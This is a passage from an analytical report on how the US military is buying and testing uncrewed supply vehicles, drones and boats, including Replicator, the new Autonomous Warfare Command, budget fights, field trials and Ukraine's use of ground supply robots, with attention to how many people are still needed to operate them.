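Hicks and Sherman also describe an earlier program that did end up automating a supply task. The Navy had planned an uncrewed aircraft that would fly from carriers to scout and strike, but turned it into a refueling tanker, the MQ-25 Stingray. Hicks and Sherman concede that this may have been the wisest course, but they present it mainly as an example of the military's resistance to uncrewed aircraft, and they quote two analysts who complained that the tanker merely supported traditional missions. Replicator was evidently not motivated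 by a wish to replace people in supply.

### A faster way to buy machines

Replicator matters here mainly because it changed how the Pentagon buys machines. Normally a regional command says what it needs, then the Joint Staff and one of the services check the request in turn, communicating by memo. Defining needs and choosing systems this way can take one or two years. For Replicator, the offices settled the question together on a secure call, while other staff worked out how many drones each company could make, what they would cost, and which existing contracts the Pentagon could use. Hicks approved the first systems in December 2023, less than four months after she announced Replicator.

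This process isn't specific to weapons. If the Army decided that driverless trucks were ready, it could buy them the same way and have them much sooner. That would affect any agreement between states to keep people in their supply lines, because a state that broke the agreement could finish automating sooner, and a rival that found out could also catch up sooner.

Replicator also created demand for mass production. The Chinese company DJI had controlled nearly all of the market for small commercial drones and many of their parts, so few American firms could make cheap drones in quantity. A large order gives a firm reason to build a production line, and perhaps to automate it. But the Pentagon was paying for drones, and it left companies to decide how many workers to use in making them.

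### Hundreds delivered, thousands on order

By most accounts, Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems by its deadline. T.S. Allen, who directed its first phase until the summer of 2025, said his team had supplied hundreds of drones and that thousands more were on contract, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*. The Washington Times (2025), which interviewed a dozen officials and industry leaders, also put the number in the hundreds. The paper cited a Congressional Research Service report, but that report relied on one former official, who may well have been Allen. The exact target and count are secret, and even some executives whose companies had Replicator contracts never learned the target.

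Defense One's commentary *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* attributes the shortfall largely to the systems themselves, many of which turned out to be unfinished or purely conceptual. According to the commentary, the drones that Replicator chose had persistent technical faults, did not fit well with existing command systems, and were too expensive and slow to make in the numbers required. It also says that Replicator failed to buy software that could command large groups of different drones.

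Some of The Washington Times's sources thought the program had favored young companies that had only prototypes to offer. Others pointed to wildfires in California, which may have slowed some factories. One former official said the Trump administration gave the program a very low priority because it had begun under Biden. Another said the services bought fewer drones during the change of administration, so the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that coordinated Replicator, had to buy some itself.

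Hicks and Sherman reply that Replicator was on track when they left office in January 2025. They write that they "cannot say for sure" whether it met its target by August and, if it did not, "cannot say why", but that it may have done so since. They also blame Congress, which passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed one for 2025, leaving the Pentagon to run all year on the previous year's terms. They note that the second group of purchases emphasized the kind of command software that critics say was missing.

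Hicks and Sherman have an interest in the program's reputation, and nobody outside the Pentagon can check their claim that it was on track. Their best evidence is that an administration hostile to much of its predecessor's work kept the program going. Hegseth, the current defense secretary, told Congress in 2025 that it had made "enormous strides." This evidence supports their claim to have changed how the Pentagon buys, but not the claim about numbers. Both accounts of the software may be right, since the Pentagon could have paid for software that didn't yet work well enough to use.

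Of all the reported causes, software most affects how many people are needed to operate drones. A program that coordinates many kinds of drone would let one person supervise a group. Without it, each type probably needs its own trained operators, and the number of people grows with the number of machines.

### From Replicator to a new command

The Pentagon split Replicator up in 2025. The second phase, which covered defense against drones, went to a new task force in August. The first phase went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command. DAWG took on larger attack drones and small uncrewed boats, while a separate program, Drone Dominance, bought small drones for combat units. That December, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said of Replicator, "It's alive," according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’*. His command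 was using it in simulations and live exercises.

Major General Steven Marks, DAWG's director, told senators that DAWG has operators and engineers work side by side near the front line, so that the people who will use a machine can find its limits while its makers can still change it (Marks, 2026, *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base*). This improves machines quickly and takes a good deal of skilled human labor.

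On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is to have some of the powers of a military service and to both buy and operate drones. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already included a four-star command for robot warfare in its version of the annual defense policy bill in June, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026).

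A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads it with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that the two had issued a one-page memo with the following dates:

- By December 4, 2026, they would tell the services what to do about career fields for robotics.
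- By December 31 they would confer with Congress about the command's powers.
- By January 7, 2027, the Pentagon would send the president its choice of commander.
- By October 1, 2027, the command would begin limited operations.

A new command of this kind needs legislation. If Congress does not pass any, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to the memo. The Pentagon could therefore set up much of the organization without a vote, but Congress would still have to fund it.

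The career fields suggest that the Pentagon expects to need people for this work for years. Hegseth said that the military needed institutional knowledge and career paths for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters." The command would also make one headquarters responsible for buying and using many of the military's robots. If someone wanted to misuse them, fewer people might have to cooperate or be deceived, a danger that MacAskill and Moorhouse raise about automated armies in general.

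### What Congress has actually provided

DAWG's budget shows why requests and appropriations should be kept apart. It received $225.9 million in the fiscal 2026 budget, according to Defense One, and the White House asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the growth, because DAWG also had money from a law passed in July 2025. More importantly, only $1 billion of the request was in the regular defense budget. The rest depended on Congress passing a separate bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some budget measures by a simple majority.

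*Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Hegseth appealed in October 2026 for about $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems. Oliverio treats this as separate from a $53.6 billion budget request for drones, but cautions that the budget does not establish whether it is the same money. It probably is, at least in part, because DAWG's $54.6 billion request includes $1 billion in regular funding, which leaves exactly $53.6 billion to come through reconciliation. Adding Hegseth's $50 billion to the request would therefore risk counting most of it twice.

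Congress seemed unlikely to approve the money. On November 12, President Trump again urged Republicans to pass the $350 billion defense package that included it, but Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, noted that it was unclear whether enough of them supported it. After the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said the full $350 billion was "not going to happen," according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He said any smaller bill would first have to address the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget.

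Senators proposed to put a small part of the money into the regular budget instead. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarizes a bill with $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG's work. Even if the $3 billion came on top of the $1 billion already in the regular budget, the total would be about 7 percent of what the White House wanted. But $3 billion alone would be 13 times DAWG's regular budget for 2026, so a serious expansion is likely even if the White House's request fails. The bill itself, the committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a committee draft on November 15, six weeks into the fiscal year. The House Appropriations Committee had advanced its own version in June by 34 votes to 27, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert’s FY 2027 defense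 spending bill* (2026).

The July 2025 law set aside $2.5 billion for small drones, Senator Roger Wicker said at a March 2026 hearing (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). Just over $1 billion of that was for the smallest kind, which pilots fly by watching video from the drone's camera. The law also included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, a line that closely matched Replicator's aims. From their own reading of the budget lines, Hicks and Sherman estimate that the law put a total of $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator had bought. They do not expect the government to confirm that figure.

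It takes time to turn an appropriation into delivered drones. Almost a year after the 2025 law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the defense money it provided to contracts and other obligations, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee cited this slow pace to argue for steady annual funding over one-time infusions. Annual bills give its members more control, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but slow spending does make it harder for a factory to plan.

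| | Sought | Provided by Congress | Ordered | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator, first phase | About $1 billion over two years | More than $200 million disclosed for 2024; true total secret | Thousands of systems by mid-2025 | Hundreds by mid-2025 |
| Drone Dominance, small drones | About 340,000 drones over two years | Just over $1 billion in 2025 | First 30,000 due to be ordered in March 2026 | First deliveries expected in March 2026 |
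| DAWG, fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion | Nothing by mid-November 2026; Senate draft adds $3 billion | – | – |

Some American drones had reached the field by then. Senator Jack Reed said at the March hearing that the United States had used hundreds of one-way attack drones against Iran over the previous few days. That was far fewer than the "hundreds of thousands" that Hegseth promised in October for the current year, or the millions he expected later.

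### How much would go to supply and manufacturing

About a quarter of the $53.6 billion request was for supply. Oliverio gives this breakdown:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defenses against uncrewed systems | 14.4 | 27% |
| Contested logistics | 13.5 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

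Contested logistics is the Pentagon's term for supplying forces while an enemy attacks the routes and depots. Some of that $13.5 billion could pay for uncrewed supply vehicles, but the category could also cover fuel storage, spare parts or more crewed transport. The total is therefore an upper limit on what this request would spend on automating supply, and the actual amount could be far lower.

Drone attacks on supply lines explain this spending. Marks told senators that a Russian unit called Rubicon uses drones to hunt artillery, supplies and resupply hubs behind the Ukrainian front. If driving a truck becomes one of the most dangerous jobs in an army, commanders will want the driver out of the cab whether or not it saves labor. Cheap attack drones could therefore speed up the automation of supply.

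The Senate draft includes little funding that is clearly for automating supply. It would provide $390 million for three used cargo ships. Another $924 million would go to suppliers and production for surface ships and submarines, partly to make manufacturing more efficient, which could include the robots and automated parts factories that shipbuilders are starting to use. The draft's $47.2 billion for additional munitions would mostly buy missiles under long-term contracts. Such contracts can persuade a company to invest in new machinery, but they don't show that it will need fewer workers.

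Drone Dominance puts more direct pressure on manufacturers. Its managers told the Senate Armed Services Committee that they publish quantities and prices in advance and hold a competition every six months, with larger orders and lower prices each time. West said the military had been paying $30,000 or $40,000 for a small drone when its adversaries paid about $500. The plan to buy 340,000 drones for $1 billion implies an average price of roughly $3,000. A company that has to cut its price that far will look for ways to use less labor, though it may look for cheaper parts first.

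Some human chokepoints in this industry come from relying on very few suppliers. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said at the same hearing that only one company in the United States, ePropelled in New Hampshire, makes the motors that propel drones. It supplies several of the firms that were about to receive orders, and the Pentagon is trying to remove Chinese parts from its drones. If ePropelled's workers walked out, they could hold up several production lines, however automated those lines were. The officials at the hearing said Pentagon lending offices could help such companies expand. More suppliers would weaken this chokepoint even if no workers were replaced by machines.

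### The people behind the drones

None of these budgets includes an operator ratio, the full count of people needed per machine, and Hicks and Sherman don't give one for the systems Replicator delivered. The $4.3 billion for "institutional systems and personnel" combines people with other costs. It would also miss most operators, because service members are paid from a different part of the defense budget, for which the Senate draft provides $202.9 billion. A drone program's budget can therefore show almost no labor even when thousands of soldiers work on the program.

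According to testimony at the March hearing, about 100 service members operated and judged drones from up to 25 companies during a two-week trial at Fort Benning, Georgia. West said that drones would soon arrive in such numbers that the services would have to set up training hubs and schools. Travis Metz, who managed the program, said that operators were "on the loop" 100 percent of the time, meaning that a person always watches and can step in. He said the next competition would favor drones that do not need constant piloting. That shift from remote control toward supervised autonomy could let each pilot handle more drones.

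It is doubtful that people can keep watching as the number of machines grows. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgement" over the use of force, but the commentary in Defense One argues that a person cannot be involved in each decision when thousands of machines operate at once. Metz's assurance and this objection can both be true if "on the loop" comes to mean watching a swarm as a whole. Operators could then still stop an attack if they understood what the swarm was doing, but the military would need far fewer of them.

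Replicator and its successors add to the work of supply, because a one-way drone also has to reach the person who launches it. The small drones in Wicker's program weigh less than 20 pounds each, so 300,000 would weigh up to 3,000 tons, about as much as 60,000 artillery shells. That isn't much over two years, but a million drones a year would weigh up to 10,000 tons, not counting crates and spare batteries. Unless the military automates delivery as well, the same forklift drivers, truck crews and ammunition handlers will have to move them.

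In November 2025, according to Hicks and Sherman, a Navy officer in a research group that advises the service's chief called for a "Replicator 3" to address this gap. It would be devoted to sustaining uncrewed forces and would build up the infrastructure, partnerships and manpower needed to keep pace with factory output.

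## Field trials: supply vehicles, boats and aircraft without crews

The call for a "Replicator 3" proposed sustaining drones in large numbers, which would be easier with supply vehicles without crews. American forces have tested such vehicles since at least 2011. Most of the tests concentrate on the journey, which is only one part of a delivery.

### Eight steps in a delivery

A delivery begins when a unit runs short of something and ends when the vehicle is back and ready for another trip.

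| Step | Could machines do it in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Request | In trials: software counts the rounds fired and detects a shortage |
| Loading | Rarely: people do it, with forklifts and hoists |
| Route planning | Partly: software plots the route, and a person usually chooses or approves it |
| Driving or flying | Yes, on suitable routes, usually with a person watching |
| Handling obstacles | Partly: a person takes over when the software cannot cope |
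| Unloading | Partly: an aircraft can release its load, but trucks mostly need people |
| Return | Yes, under the same conditions as the outward trip |
| Recovery and repair | No |

The Army has begun to automate resupply requests. In December 2025, infantry soldiers at Fort Dix tested equipment that tracks how much ammunition they use and detects when they need more, according to Barth (2026), in *Small unit resupply to streamline Soldier reengagement on the battlefield*. The equipment would spare soldiers from counting rounds during a fight, but it would also remove a person who could confirm that a request was real, which matters if forged orders are a danger.

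Loading is harder to automate. The Army's main heavy supply truck, the Palletized Load System (PLS), has a hydraulic arm that hoists a loaded platform aboard, but the driver normally works the arm, so an army that removes the driver also loses the loader unless it automates the arm. Stratom, a company in the Army's newest supply program, is to work on this kind of cargo handling (Molinelli, 2026, *US Army selects 5 for Project SUSTAINMENT*). AM General, also in the program, has been promoting a driverless truck that can carry a crane, which a person operates by wireless remote control.

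The Army wants a truck that can switch between three ways of driving: following other vehicles in a convoy, driving a planned route from one waypoint to the next, and remote control by a soldier. A June 2026 notice about the Army's self-driving truck kits, reproduced in SamSearch's *AUTONOMOUS TRANSPORT VEHICLE SYSTEM (ATV-S)* (2026), lists these modes. Remote control is the obvious fallback when a truck reaches an obstacle its software cannot handle, such as a fallen tree or a washed-out road.

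Recovering broken-down vehicles has received much less attention. A crew can change a tire or hitch their truck to another one, but an uncrewed truck has to wait for help. In June 2026 the Army was still asking companies for ideas about recovering vehicles without people, according to a notice summarized by Govly (2026), a site that tracks government contracts. For now, each breakdown may send a recovery crew onto the dangerous road that the uncrewed truck was meant to keep people off.

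### Two cargo helicopters in Afghanistan

The Marine Corps began using an uncrewed cargo helicopter, the K-MAX, in Afghanistan in 2011, when roadside bombs made supply convoys especially dangerous. Lockheed Martin and Kaman Aerospace had adapted the helicopter, which carries its load on a sling, to fly without a pilot.

Before the K-MAX unmanned helicopter went to Afghanistan, it had to pass a five-day test in the United States, in heat and terrain much like Afghanistan's. The Navy and Marines required it to carry 6,000 pounds a day. It carried 33,400 pounds in all, 11 percent more than required, according to *Cargo UAS to deploy, keeping trucks off the road* by NAVAIR, the Navy's aircraft development and purchasing command. The K-MAX made its first delivery in Afghanistan on December 17, 2011, taking roughly 3,500 pounds of cargo, mostly food, from Camp Dwyer to a smaller base, Combat Outpost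 Payne. The job took about an hour and a half. *Unmanned helicopter makes first delivery for Marines in Afghanistan* (Boling, 2011) reports that a convoy had been due to carry that cargo.

The Marines planned a six-month trial but kept two of the helicopters flying for about two and a half years. Space Daily's *K MAX Unmanned Aerial Cargo Hauler Exceeds Million Pound Milestone* (2012) gives the manufacturers' figures for the early months, which include six missions a day, a record of 28,800 pounds in one day, and more than a million pounds in under four months. That total averages more than 8,000 pounds a day. Six loads as heavy as the first would have totaled 21,000 pounds, so either many loads were lighter or the helicopters usually flew fewer than six missions a day.

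By the end of the deployment, the two helicopters had moved more than 4.5 million pounds, according to Lockheed Martin (2014). That averages about 5,000 pounds a day, somewhat less than the Marines had required in the five-day test. Bad weather, low demand and accidents all reduce such an average. Defense Industry Daily's *Unmanned Hellos* records that one of the helicopters crashed at Camp Leatherneck in June 2013 during an autonomous resupply mission.

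The K-MAX flew without a pilot aboard but still needed people on the ground. Marines operated it, and someone had to prepare each load and attach it to the sling. Maintenance was light, with the companies reporting less than one hour of mechanics' work per flight hour. But a $6.7 million contract in March 2013 paid Lockheed to support the two helicopters until September, with 90 percent of the work to be done outside the United States. The K-MAX reduced the number of people on bombed roads. Its full operator ratio is harder to work out because the published figures leave out the people who operated and loaded it.

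Defense One's *Marines' trail-blazing unmanned helicopter returns home* (2014) reported that the K-MAX had exceeded expectations but that the Marine Corps was putting both helicopters into storage. The American withdrawal from Afghanistan probably explains much of that decision, since the helicopter had been useful for supplying outposts there while the roads were being bombed.

### Why the robot trucks went back to their drivers

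The same roadside bombs led the Army to try removing drivers from its convoys. In 2017 it started a leader-follower project that put a self-driving kit from the company Robotic Research on PLS trucks. The kit used the radar and lidar (laser ranging) found on commercial vehicles, with special software for driving off-road.

From September 2020 a truck company at Fort Polk, Louisiana, fitted the kit to all 60 of its trucks for a year-long demonstration. One truck with a crew of two led four without crews, or 0.4 soldiers per truck before counting loaders and mechanics. Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the Army intended to equip six such companies, or 360 trucks, beginning with four new companies in fiscal 2023. They said the trucks had already shown they could drive on any surface and in any conditions as if each had a full crew, but did not report how often trucks had failed or soldiers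 had intervened. One of them commanded the truck company and another led the Army's work on the capability, so they were well informed but had a stake in its success.

Two years later the Army shut the project down. Robotic Research said it had received $53.1 million for the final five years of work. An Army spokeswoman said the trucks would go back to being non-robotic, according to Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* (2023).

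The stated reason was that the Army now wanted to choose among self-driving systems that companies had already developed, instead of continuing to develop its own software and combine it with the companies' equipment. An official at the Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the new competition, said in connection with a similar project that private firms had revolutionized uncrewed ground vehicles over the previous two decades.

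That is a reasonable explanation, but it does not show how well the old trucks worked. If they drove as well as Johnson and colleagues described, the Army gave up a lot by removing the kits. Perhaps the trucks did well in training but were too expensive to produce, or needed more help than the article implied. The Army does not seem to have published the data that would settle this.

The replacement program, the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S), has moved slowly:

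- In December 2023 the Army awarded $14.8 million to three companies for four prototypes each, or about $1.2 million per prototype. Higgins (2023), in *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System*, reported that it had options for 41 in all.
- By February 2025 two companies remained: Carnegie Robotics and Forterra, the new name of Robotic Research. Officials hoped to have trucks in the fleet as soon as 2027 if budgets allowed, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* (2025).
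- That month Major General Michelle Donahue said that running the government on temporary funding was holding the trucks up, as Roaten, in *Budget delays to impact US Army Autonomous Transport Vehicle system fielding*, reported.
- The Army then chose Carnegie and aimed to give prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal 2027, or about spring 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*.
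- In June 2026 it invited Carnegie alone to propose terms for a ten-year production contract.

In December 2025 an Army official told Breaking Defense that the leader-follower program was continuing under a new acquisition office. The official presumably meant the replacement program, since the Army had already ended the original. If the schedule holds, soldiers will test self-driving PLS trucks in 2027, more than six years after a company of soldiers began testing them at Fort Polk. The technology may be much better this time, but the delay suggests that purchasing and budgets can preserve human jobs for years after a machine first appears able to do them. Replicator's faster buying process could shorten that delay.

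### A crowd of trials in early 2027

The Army is also pursuing smaller vehicles for the stretch between its heavy trucks and the fighting. Loads on this stretch are lighter, but drivers are more exposed.

Project Sustainment, announced in August 2026, is for medium-sized vehicles that carry supplies close to the front line. The Army chose AM General, American Rheinmetall, Carnegie Robotics, HDT Robotics and Stratom, and gave them 18 months. It did not say how much it would pay. American Rheinmetall will provide four hybrid-powered vehicles, according to FleetOwner's *American Rheinmetall secures contract for autonomous hybrid UGVs supporting U.S. Army sustainment*. Each vehicle is meant to help supply a company of soldiers, usually 100 to 200 people, according to EDR Magazine's *American Rheinmetall Awarded U.S. Army Contract for Project Sustainment*. Soldiers could direct the vehicles by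 radio.

The vehicles in the U.S. Army's Infantry Last Tactical Mile program would carry supplies over the final stretch to the front and bring the wounded back. John (2026), in *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*, names six companies and says the Army will use soldiers' experience with the vehicles to decide on production. Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program* (2026) describes the aim as replacing humans with uncrewed vehicles in contested areas. The program puts the jobs of drivers and stretcher bearers at risk, though most of them would presumably be glad to avoid the danger.

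The Army has a more direct labor-saving aim on its own bases. The Pentagon has more than 150,000 ordinary cars, vans and trucks, and soldiers drive some of them as an assigned duty. A competition called ROADS offers companies up to $30 million in prizes for self-driving replacements, partly to reduce the demand on soldiers. Alex Miller, the chief technology officer for the Army's chief of staff, wants them to have more time for activities "other than driving water and MREs around post," according to Nieberg (2026), in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*. (MREs are packaged meals.)

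| Program | Sum announced | Next step after November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ATV-S, heavy trucks | $14.8 million for the first prototypes | Prototypes to a unit by about spring 2027 |
| Project Sustainment, medium vehicles | None | Tests with units planned for January–March 2027 |
| Infantry Last Tactical Mile, front-line vehicles | None | Assessment with a unit in early 2027 |
| ROADS, vehicles on bases | Up to $30 million in prizes | Safety tests until the end of 2026 |

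These sums are small compared with the $13.5 billion the Pentagon requested for contested logistics. They pay for prototypes and prizes. An army that had already decided to remove its drivers would be placing much larger orders.

In June 2026 the Marine Corps signed a production contract for autonomous ground vehicles, which Seck (2026), in *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*, calls the first of its kind. The vehicles do not do general supply work; Williams (2026), in *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*, reports that they are for units that defend against air attack. The contract shows that a service is willing to buy self-driving vehicles in production, but it is little evidence of whether the service would trust them with its supplies.

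### Deliveries by sea and air

Supplying islands is a different problem because trucks cannot reach them. In August 2026, the Army opened a competition for autonomous air and ground deliveries across contested island chains in the Pacific (Hepburn 2026, *G-TEAD USARPAC ACE 27-01*). The Army asked for technology at least as mature as a prototype that had already worked in realistic conditions.

A $5.9 million contract for Neya Systems, announced in November 2026, links boats and ground vehicles in one fuel delivery. As Seapower Magazine's *Neya Systems Wins $6M Large-Scale Autonomous Fuel Distribution Contract* (2026) describes the plan:

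1. Uncrewed boats from Textron Systems take on fuel in auxiliary tanks.
2. They find their own way along routes of more than 100 nautical miles to a transfer station on shore.
3. The station distributes the fuel among several uncrewed vehicles from AM General.
4. The vehicles carry it inland, with one operator overseeing the whole fleet.

Because the fuel is split among several vehicles, the enemy cannot stop the delivery by hitting one of them. Labor would be the bottleneck at the transfers, where someone probably has to connect hoses, check for leaks and deal with spills. Neya does not say in its announcement who would do this or how many gallons the fleet would carry. Its "single operator" is a supervisor, so a full operator ratio would have to include the people at both ends of the sea crossing.

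Other vessels are at an earlier stage. The Marine Corps has experimented with low-profile boats modeled on the craft that drug smugglers use to avoid radar. In October 2026, Schmid (2026) reported in *US Army Helicopter Flight Puts Autonomous Barge Tech To The Test* that a military helicopter had, for the first time, landed on an autonomous barge for resupply. Such a barge could serve as a floating depot that sails without a crew, though somebody would still have to load it.

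In the air, the services are buying small drones and testing larger ones. The Army ordered its first JTAARS cargo drones from SURVICE Engineering in late 2025 for an aviation brigade to assess, according to Harrison's *Army Awards Initial Delivery of Joint Tactical Autonomous Aerial Resupply Systems* (2025). It signed a production contract in March 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *PM UAS awards production contract for Joint Autonomous Aerial Resupply Systems* (2026). Small cargo drones have therefore moved through purchasing much faster than driverless trucks. The Marines already have a drone that lifts about 150 pounds. Companies will demonstrate possible new cargo drones for them in Huntsville, Alabama, in early 2027, according to Peck's *Defense contractors to demo cargo drones for US Marine Corps* (2026).

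Airbus is testing an uncrewed version of a full-size helicopter, the UH-72. In the aircraft's seventh flight test, control stations in widely separated places could each command it, according to Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities* (2026). This could make missions less dependent on any one station, though it wouldn't reduce the labor involved. If the crew at one station refused to fly a mission, or an attack disabled the station, a crew hundreds of miles away could take over.

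### Measured against a brigade

The daily supply needs of a brigade, which has several thousand soldiers, depend on how hard it is fighting and how far it moves. For a rough comparison, if the 18 howitzers supporting a brigade each fire 100 shells in a day, at about 100 pounds a shell, they need about 90 tons of shells alone.

| | Pounds | Share of the howitzers' daily need |
|---|---|---|
| Marine resupply drone, one flight | 150 | 0.1% |
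| Two K-MAX helicopters, average day | 5,000 | 3% |
| Two K-MAX helicopters, record day | 28,800 | 16% |
| One PLS truck, one trip | 33,000 | 18% |
| Five PLS trucks, one driven and four following | 165,000 | 92% |

In five days of testing, the K-MAX carried about one truckload. Small drones are even further from meeting the need. A drone that lifts 150 pounds can carry only one shell and its propellant, so supplying these guns would take 1,800 flights a day. If two people needed ten minutes to load and relaunch each drone, that would be 600 hours of work, or 50 people on 12-hour shifts. Moving the same shells by truck would take far fewer people, even with a driver in each truck.

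Fuel adds to the gap. An armored brigade has more than 80 Abrams tanks, each holding about 500 gallons, so filling them once takes at least 40,000 gallons, or more than 130 tons.

A few pounds of blood or radio batteries can help a cut-off platoon more than a truckload of shells a day later. In June 2026, UAS Magazine's *TB2 Aerospace demonstrates autonomous cargo delivery system for U.S. Air Force* reported that drones had delivered 22-pound loads to a unit that defends air bases, where such loads could be useful. But automating small deliveries would leave a brigade nearly as dependent on human labor as before, because most of its supplies, by weight, travel in trucks.

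### How demanding the tests were

The ROADS trial shows how carefully testers may choose their conditions. Human drivers spent the first weeks mapping approved routes around Fort Benning. The companies will next test the software with a safety driver before any vehicle drives with no one on board. The routes avoid the airfield, tactical compounds and ammunition supply points. These precautions are sensible on a base full of trainees, but they mean the trial does not cover the ammunition handling that armed forces depend on in war.

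*US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the Army was preparing to test Arctic supply robots at a cold-weather event at Camp Ripley in central Minnesota. Winters there are severe, but the ground is far more accessible than in much of Alaska. DVIDS (2025), the US military's media service, reported that a Swedish officer at a resupply demonstration during a 2025 Arctic exercise said floods, marshland and unreliable ice made air delivery especially valuable in the far north. A robot that performs well on Minnesota snow might therefore still be unusable on a thawing river.

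Airbus, Neya and TB2 Aerospace announced their own progress, and companies seldom issue press releases about flights that went wrong. The five-day K-MAX test is more informative because a government body set a target beforehand and published the result. There seems to be no comparable public report on the Army's trucks, and in particular no official figure for how many miles they drive between failures or between human interventions.

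The average distance a truck travels before needing help would largely determine how many people a convoy needs. Suppose nine driverless trucks follow a leader for 50 miles, covering 450 miles in total. If each needs help on average once every 1,000 miles, and these incidents are independent, the chance that none needs help is e^(−0.45), or about 64 percent. More than a third of trips would need somebody to step in. A single truck with the same software would finish 95 percent of its trips unaided. For nine followers to match that, each would have to average about 9,000 miles between incidents.

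A similar calculation applies to one operator who supervises many vehicles from a distance. If each vehicle needs attention a tenth of the time, at random, two or more will need it at once about 8 percent of the time in a group of five, and 26 percent in a group of ten. One operator could still manage if the vehicles can stop safely and wait, but waiting is dangerous within range of enemy drones.

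Enemy interference would also undermine the assumption that vehicles get into trouble independently. A jammer that cut every vehicle's link to its operator could leave the whole fleet needing help at once, with nobody able to provide it remotely. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a February briefing from its autonomy office, lists electronic warfare, hacking, bandwidth and power among the challenges the office still has to address. A fleet that could drive on without a link would need fewer operators and be harder to jam, but it would also be harder for a person to stop.

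## Wartime use: supply robots in Ukraine

Ukrainian units already send supply robots through jamming and drone attacks about a thousand times a day. Most of these ground robots are low vehicles on tracks or wheels, small enough to fit in a trailer, and soldiers steer them remotely. They take ammunition, water and batteries to front-line positions and often bring wounded soldiers back.

### Why robots took over the last few kilometers

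*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how supplies reach Ukrainian positions. Large trucks take them to distribution points in the rear, where soldiers move the load to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally carry it on foot. Each transfer means smaller loads and more trips, and Russian reconnaissance crews look for patterns in these trips. Some soldiers have walked as far as 25 kilometers (about 15 miles) to or from the front.

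Small drones have made this stretch deadly. They can find and attack a pickup or a medic in the open within minutes, according to Bidochko's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* (2026). Units have scattered and dug in to survive, so they need more batteries, jammers and building materials, which are now harder to deliver. Rescues are just as dangerous. In one case in CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline*, a drone killed the driver of an armored vehicle sent for a wounded soldier, and six more people were injured in later attempts to reach the soldier.

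Ukraine is short of soldiers and pays about $340,000 in compensation for each one killed. The same money would buy and deploy about 35 robots, according to The Insider's *Robots in arms*. Commanders therefore have good reason to send a robot even if it takes as many people to operate.

The number of lives the robots have saved is harder to establish. According to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, the Ukrainian General Staff reported that robots have cut casualties by up to 30 percent. Bidochko writes that the figure came from a 2024 General Staff model of what systematic use could achieve. The figure seems more likely to be a forecast, since Ukrainian industry delivered only about 2,000 ground robots that year.

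### A thousand missions a day

Deliveries rose to 15,000 robots in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine would produce 50,000 in 2026. *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that the Defense Ministry had contracted 25,000 for the first half of the year. But UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* puts orders at just over 22,000 for the first seven months, so purchasing may have fallen behind schedule.

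The ministry's monthly counts of supply and evacuation missions appear in Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026). These are some of them:

| Month in 2026 | Missions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| July | 19,935 | 643 |
| September | 28,491 | 950 |
| October | 31,398 | 1,013 |

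At least until May, the growth in missions came mainly from more units using robots. Bidochko reports that the number of units using them rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. Dividing total missions by these counts gives an average of 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May.

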